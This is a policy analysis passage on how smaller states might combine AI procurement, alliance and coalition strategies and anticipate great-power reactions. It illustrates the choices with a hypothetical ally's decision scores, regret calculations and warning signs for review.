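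Crisis games can test situations that nobody wants to see happen. Johnson describes an experimental RAND war game in which escalation risk was generally lower when people made most of the decisions, even with highly autonomous systems, though he calls the findings tentative. A game about smaller states would need a third team, playing Japan for example. In half the games, chosen at random, Japan would have its own warning system, and in the other half it would see only what its patron showed it. The organisers could record who raised an alert, how soon leaders spoke to each other and whether anyone attacked.

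Such games take a lot of people. If 40 per cent of games without the independent warning ended in an attack, compared with 20 per cent of games with it, researchers would need about 80 games of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. RUSI suggests using AI simulations to explore many possible paths to escalation. The simulations could help organisers decide which versions to play with officials, but AI players may escalate for reasons that people wouldn't.

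Researchers should decide beforehand what would change their minds. The thresholds below are suggestions.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Few studies connect smaller states' choices to the risk of war | A search in several languages finds that at least a fifth of studies on AI and stability do so |
| Military AI's traits weaken great-power monopolies (Cai and Zhang) | Smaller states fall further behind in working systems, even where they can copy the software |
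| Chokepoint holders restrain great powers (Cai and Zhang) | Great powers impose the same restrictions whether or not the holders object |
| Using several suppliers protects a state from coercion (Cai and Zhang) | States with several suppliers give in as often as similar states with one |
| AI-assisted regional defences discourage intervention (Cai and Zhang) | Great powers threaten or attack states with these defences as often as similar states without them |
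| Smaller states' fast or immature AI makes escalation more likely (Cai and Zhang) | Games with such systems produce no more mistaken attacks than games without them |
| Cyber defence and partnerships help small states in most futures (Colmenares-Zapata) | States that adopt them recover from attacks no faster than similar states that don't |
| Including more states produces more stable rules (Soliman) | Governments break widely negotiated rules as often as rules that a few states wrote |
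| Great-power forces matter so much that smaller states add little | Smaller states' choices still help to predict crises after researchers account for great-power forces and alliances |

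## Combining the options and anticipating great-power reactions

Governments have to sign contracts, buy weapons and vote at the United Nations long before researchers can tell them which choices make war less likely. So they need a mix of options that would work in several possible futures, and they should expect the great powers to respond to whatever they choose.

### Two planning frameworks

Girardi and colleagues, writing for the Dutch institute HCSS, describe four strategies for small and middle powers, mainly European states and others with similar aims.

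- Preserving the order means paying for and reforming bodies such as the UN and NATO. Rules stay predictable, but a great power can block reform.
- Building coalitions means working in small groups on one problem at a time. Small groups decide faster, though they also create overlapping rules.
- Balancing blocs means keeping ties with rival sides. Finland did this during the Cold War by signing a treaty with the Soviet Union while trading with Western Europe. It makes a state harder to coerce but costs it trust.
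- Breaking the system means leaving existing institutions and building new ones. Sweden tried to impose its own order on the Baltic in the early 1700s, and a coalition led by Russia defeated it.

A state can mix these strategies, but Girardi and colleagues emphasize coalitions most. A coalition would start with a few like-minded members and later admit others that met certain conditions, much as the European Union does. Members would buy weapons together and invest in two or three technologies in which they could lead the world, such as chip packaging or AI that needs less computing power.

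The main text doesn't discuss how AI could change a war or how a nuclear crisis might escalate. A coalition could follow its advice on joint procurement and still buy missiles that frightened a nuclear-armed neighbour. Tim Sweijs, who co-wrote it, has written elsewhere about the risk of war. His 2023 War on the Rocks article, *Mind the Middle Powers*, lists local conflicts that drew in great powers, from Korea to Syria and Libya, and he revisited the argument in *The Mighty Middle Powers* (2025).

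The Carnegie Endowment's framework starts from technology. Winter-Levy and colleagues set out four scenarios based on how fast the best AI improves and how far it stays ahead of open-source models and other cheap alternatives.

| | Small gap between the best and cheaper models | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

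Winter-Levy and colleagues expect control of a supply-chain chokepoint to help most in Chokepoint World, where a few companies pull far ahead and learn to stop rivals from copying their models. When the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open and gather information.

One argument against waiting too long is that Taiwan's early investment in chips and China's in electric vehicles succeeded. But Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government attempt to leap ahead in AI, ran from 1982 to 1992 and produced few commercial products.

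Neither variable measures the risk of war. In Chokepoint World, the patron could stay restrained or start a war, and an ally would fare very differently in each case. But the variables could still affect that risk. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI automates most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. A rival that believed this would have a reason to sabotage the leader's data centres or suppliers before falling further behind. The owner of a chokepoint may therefore be most likely to be attacked in the same scenario that gives it the most influence.

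An HCSS coalition can use Carnegie's scenarios to help decide what to do. A shared project to train a frontier model makes more sense if cheap models stay far behind. If they keep catching up, members would do better to spend the money on servers and on people who know how to use the models.

### Where the options help or obstruct one another

Integrating its forces with an ally's makes it harder for a smaller state to hedge. Security rules for a shared command network would probably exclude Chinese software, so the state could not use a Chinese open-weight model, its cheapest fallback, on that network. It could still run one on separate civilian machines and choose a French or Japanese supplier as its military backup.

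An ally that hedges can lose its patron's trust. Finland's experience is a poor guide for Japan, because Finland had no American promise of protection to lose. The HCSS paper gives a more worrying example in Bavaria, which took subsidies and guarantees from both France and the Habsburg emperor, then sided with France in the War of the Spanish Succession. After France and Bavaria lost at Blenheim in 1704, the emperor's troops occupied Bavaria for about a decade.

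An ally can use a second supplier without looking disloyal to Washington. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* describes European governments looking for ways to reduce Washington's leverage over their military decisions. It argues that the best outcome for Washington would be European forces that complement American ones. An ally can make that more likely by choosing a second system that uses the same data formats as American forces. If the main system failed in a war, both the ally and the United States would have a backup.

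A government's arms-control positions can conflict with its procurement. If it campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and then buys drones that can do so, other states will cite the contract against it in Geneva. The government could avoid this by settling its policy before buying and requiring suppliers to leave that function out.

Shared software makes this harder, because an American update could add a function that a treaty forbids its members to use. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions offers a partial solution. It lets members fight alongside non-members, as long as the members don't use the banned weapons themselves or expressly request cluster munitions when they control the choice of munitions. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include a similar rule, though members would need to be able to disable the forbidden function on their own equipment.

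Other options also work well together. Models that a state runs at home support its denial forces and serve as a fallback if a foreign supplier cuts it off. Announcing drone exercises helps neighbours see that new drones are defensive. An ally with a working alternative can press harder for consultation because it can wait to sign.

### How great powers may react

A great power's response depends on what it wants from AI. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* distinguishes three aims. A government preparing for war keeps its best systems for itself and a few trusted partners. One that wants economic dominance sells its systems as widely as possible. One that wants a sphere of influence offers access in return for loyalty.

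Middle powers have the hardest choice when the two leading countries pursue different aims. If the United States restricts its models while China sells good ones cheaply, a US ally can make large political concessions to get the best AI or save money with the second best. Choosing the cheaper models could leave it vulnerable if the restricted ones later became essential for defence.

#### Inducements

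Access to chips and models is the obvious inducement. Forethought's plan for making a cut-off too damaging depends on deals for such access. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) thinks that tying Europe's industry to American AI companies would only let those companies capture more of it.

Bargaining power depends largely on which side could end the arrangement with less disruption to itself. A data centre can't be moved, so its host country could seize it or cut its power. But the owner can withdraw a model in an hour, while a factory that has reorganised around that model might need a year to adapt. Hosting data centres also didn't exempt any country from the June 2026 access cut. For now the evidence favours Caffarra's view, although a host with a tested substitute for the model would be in a much better position.

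#### Exclusivity demands

The State Department addressed its draft letter about Pax Silica to the 35 signatories of a separate American statement on AI, a wider group than the coalition's members. According to Brookings, the letter describes signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment, and China's rival organisation had 29 founding members when it launched in July 2026.

Girardi and colleagues include a much older case of a coalition that became harder to leave. In the fifth century BCE, Greek cities joined a league under Athens for protection against Persia. Athens later moved the league's treasury to its own city and used force against members that tried to leave, such as Naxos. The United States hasn't done anything comparable, but a government should still check a coalition's exit rules before joining.

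#### Coercion

Brookings thinks Washington might respond to an independent middle-power project by attaching conditions to chip licences or tightening the terms of cloud contracts. Washington could also use its security relationships to discourage participation, or raise tariffs under Section 232, an American law on imports that threaten national security. A coalition could prepare by keeping spare chips and making its software easy to move between providers.

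Sources disagree about how openly middle powers should use supply-chain leverage. Winter-Levy and colleagues want them to identify this leverage and use it to secure access. Brookings warns that treating it as a weapon would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. A government can partly follow both by privately telling Washington what damage a cut-off would do, while avoiding public threats that it would later have to carry out or abandon.

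#### Substitution

Marks argues in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways* that American control over supply chains may encourage middle powers to escape it. A middle power that uses its own chokepoint can likewise encourage its target to escape it, as Japan found after it restricted chemical exports to South Korea. A great power can also move its bases and sensors from an ally's territory to another country, which would reduce the ally's influence over how the great power fights.

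#### Courting defectors

A great power can weaken a coalition by offering a few members separate deals. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that American leadership in frontier AI gives Washington only a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how the technology spreads. If US officials agree, they have a reason to offer such deals before a coalition can build an alternative.

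Suppose six countries share a computing centre that is worth 10 to each of them if at least five take part, but only 2 to each if fewer do. The United States could break up the group by offering two members 11 each to leave. It would spend 22, and the other four would lose 8 each. If members already expected two others to leave, an offer of 3 would be enough to persuade another to leave, because staying would be worth only 2.

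A deposit would help. If each country paid in 5 and lost it on leaving, the United States would have to offer more than 15 to each of the first two, or more than 7 once members had begun to panic. Governments would probably resist paying a large deposit, especially if they expected to need to leave.

### An invented ally's decision

Officials in a hypothetical country that has no nuclear weapons and hosts American bases consider three futures for the next ten years. The United States, the country's patron, might supply AI and stay restrained, supply AI but draw the country into a war, or cut off the supply. The officials score three strategies out of 10 in each future: relying on the alliance, using several suppliers, and building denial forces that run on AI models kept in the country.

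| Strategy | Patron supplies AI and stays restrained | Patron supplies AI but draws the ally into war | Patron cuts supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance reliance | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Several suppliers | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Denial forces with home-run models | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Relying on an alliance works best in the first future, because the state gets the best technology without paying for duplicate systems, and worst after a cut-off, because the state has no fallback. Denial forces are expensive, use somewhat weaker models and bring little benefit in peacetime, but they keep working in both bad futures. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* says states unable to build frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. The first and last strategies are milder forms of those two options.

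Officials find a strategy's expected score by multiplying its score in each future by the chance of that future and adding the results. If the chances are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, alliance reliance gets $0.6\times9+0.3\times4+0.1\times1=6.7$. They can also calculate regret, which is how far a strategy falls short of the best one in a given future. After a cut-off, for example, alliance reliance scores 1 and denial forces score 7, so alliance reliance has a regret of 6.

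| Strategy | Expected score with chances of 60, 30 and 10% | Expected score with chances of 30, 30 and 40% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance reliance | **6.7** | 4.3 | 6 |
| Several suppliers | 5.9 | 5.6 | **3** |
| Denial forces with home-run models | 5.8 | **6.4** | 4 |

The best strategy differs in each column. Alliance reliance leads when a restrained patron is likely, because its score of 9 then gets the most weight. Denial forces lead when a cut-off becomes a serious possibility. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret would choose several suppliers, which never scores far below the best strategy. This rule doesn't use probabilities, so it suits officials who can't agree on them, but it gives an unlikely future as much weight as a likely one.

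If the chance of being drawn into war stays at 30 per cent, denial forces become a better option than relying on the alliance once the chance of a cut-off passes 19 per cent. The officials therefore only need to agree on whether a cut-off is clearly more or less likely than about one in five, which doesn't require a precise forecast.

On these scores, using several suppliers never has the highest expected score, whatever the probabilities, because a mixture of the other two strategies could beat it. If the ally put 30 per cent of its effort into the alliance and 70 per cent into denial, and the scores combined in the same proportions, it would get 6.2, 6.1 and 5.2 in the three futures, slightly more than it would get from using several suppliers in each.

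In practice, the benefits of combined strategies may not simply add together. A patron might share its best AI only with fully committed allies, and half an air-defence network may protect much less than half the country. But the strategies could also reinforce each other, since an ally that can hold out for a month gives its patron time to send help. Officials should score both the three pure strategies and the mixtures they could build.

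### Why the scores are judgments

Nobody can measure these scores, and small changes in them can alter the ranking. If denial forces also protected the country from ordinary cyberattacks in peacetime, an official might raise the first score for those forces from 5 to 7. With the probabilities unchanged, the option's expected score would rise from 5.8 to 7.0, ahead of alliance reliance.

The scale is also questionable. A drop from 6 to 4 might stand for higher costs in one future and thousands of deaths in another, yet the calculation treats the two drops alike. A government that finds some outcomes unacceptable should rule out strategies that make them likely before it averages the scores.

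The choice of strategy can also change the probabilities, as Snyder's dilemma of abandonment and entrapment implies. If relying on the alliance raised the chance of being drawn in from 30 to 50 per cent and left the chance of a cut-off at 10 per cent, that strategy's expected score would fall from 6.7 to 5.7, the lowest of the options.

Another weakness of the regret rule is that adding an option nobody wants can change which strategy it selects. Suppose a fourth strategy is added that scores 1, 1 and 10. The best possible result after a cut-off is now 10, so the largest regret for several suppliers rises to 5, while the largest regret for denial forces stays at 4. The rule now selects denial forces, although neither strategy has changed.

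The defence ministry, the finance ministry and an outside group could each score the options separately and compare results. If they disagree about the effects of a cut-off, a two-week test without the foreign supplier could settle part of the disagreement. It would be harder to test whether the patron would start a war.

### The other three positions

A non-aligned state such as Indonesia has no promise of protection, so it gains less than an ally would from relying on one patron. If the 9 in the example were a 6 and the original probabilities and other scores stayed the same, relying on one patron would score 4.9, below the 5.9 for using several suppliers.

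ORF Middle East, a research institute, reports that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business uses and cost much less than American ones. It advises middle powers to plan how to leave a supplier before choosing it. Singapore has attracted research centres from Google, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei by working with both the US and China. But Atlas Institute (2025) cautions that other states can't fully copy Singapore, because its wealth, efficiency and location are unusual.

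For a nuclear-armed state below great-power rank, a compromised nuclear command system could be far worse than any other failure. Pakistan should therefore reject any strategy that lets a foreign company disable or inspect its nuclear command software, however well that strategy scores on average. It can then use average scores to decide everything else. Britain already draws its Trident missiles from a pool shared with the United States, so complete independence would be extremely expensive. It could still keep its own warning and command software while relying on the alliance for less sensitive work.

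A chokepoint may make alliance reliance more attractive to the Netherlands by reducing the chance that the patron cuts supply. Taiwan also holds a chokepoint but is much more likely to be at war. If the chances of the three futures were 40, 50 and 10 per cent, denial forces would score highest at 6.2, followed by several suppliers at 5.9 and alliance reliance at 5.7. These figures probably still understate Taiwan's need for denial, because the war would be fought over its own territory.

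### Signs that should trigger a review

A government should decide in advance which developments would make it reconsider its choice, and name the office that watches for each one. Otherwise, ministers who have just signed a large contract may find reasons to ignore bad news. The one-year threshold below is only a suggestion.

| Sign | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| The patron tells allies to drop a second supplier or leave another AI group | The chance of a cut-off and the price of hedging |
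| The patron uses the ally's bases or data for an attack without asking | The chance of being drawn into a war |
| The best models move more than a year ahead of open-weight ones | Whether models run at home are good enough for defence |
| A buyer gets a substitute for a chokepoint product to work | How long the state's leverage will last |
| A coalition partner accepts a separate deal | Whether the remaining members can resist pressure |
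| A nuclear-armed neighbour begins to keep warheads on its launchers | Whether the state's own missiles or sensors have frightened it |
| Great powers settle a question about an ally without consulting it | The chance of abandonment |

A dramatic meeting between great powers can be a weak reason to change strategy. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and some people called it a second Yalta, after the 1945 conference at which the leading Allies discussed Europe's future. *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), a Straits Times column by Gideon Rachman, says that the three leaders agreed on nothing significant. An agreement on which countries may buy frontier models would be a strong reason to change strategy.

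The invented ally can also estimate how much one piece of evidence should change its forecast. Suppose it starts with a 10 per cent chance of a cut-off, and Washington then demands that it drop its second supplier. If a patron that will later cut supply is three times as likely to make such a demand as one that won't, the chance of a cut-off rises to 25 per cent. The other two futures shrink in proportion, to 50 and 25 per cent. Denial forces then score 6.0 and the other two strategies 5.75 each, so this demand alone would change the ally's first choice, though the margin is smaller than the likely error in the scores.
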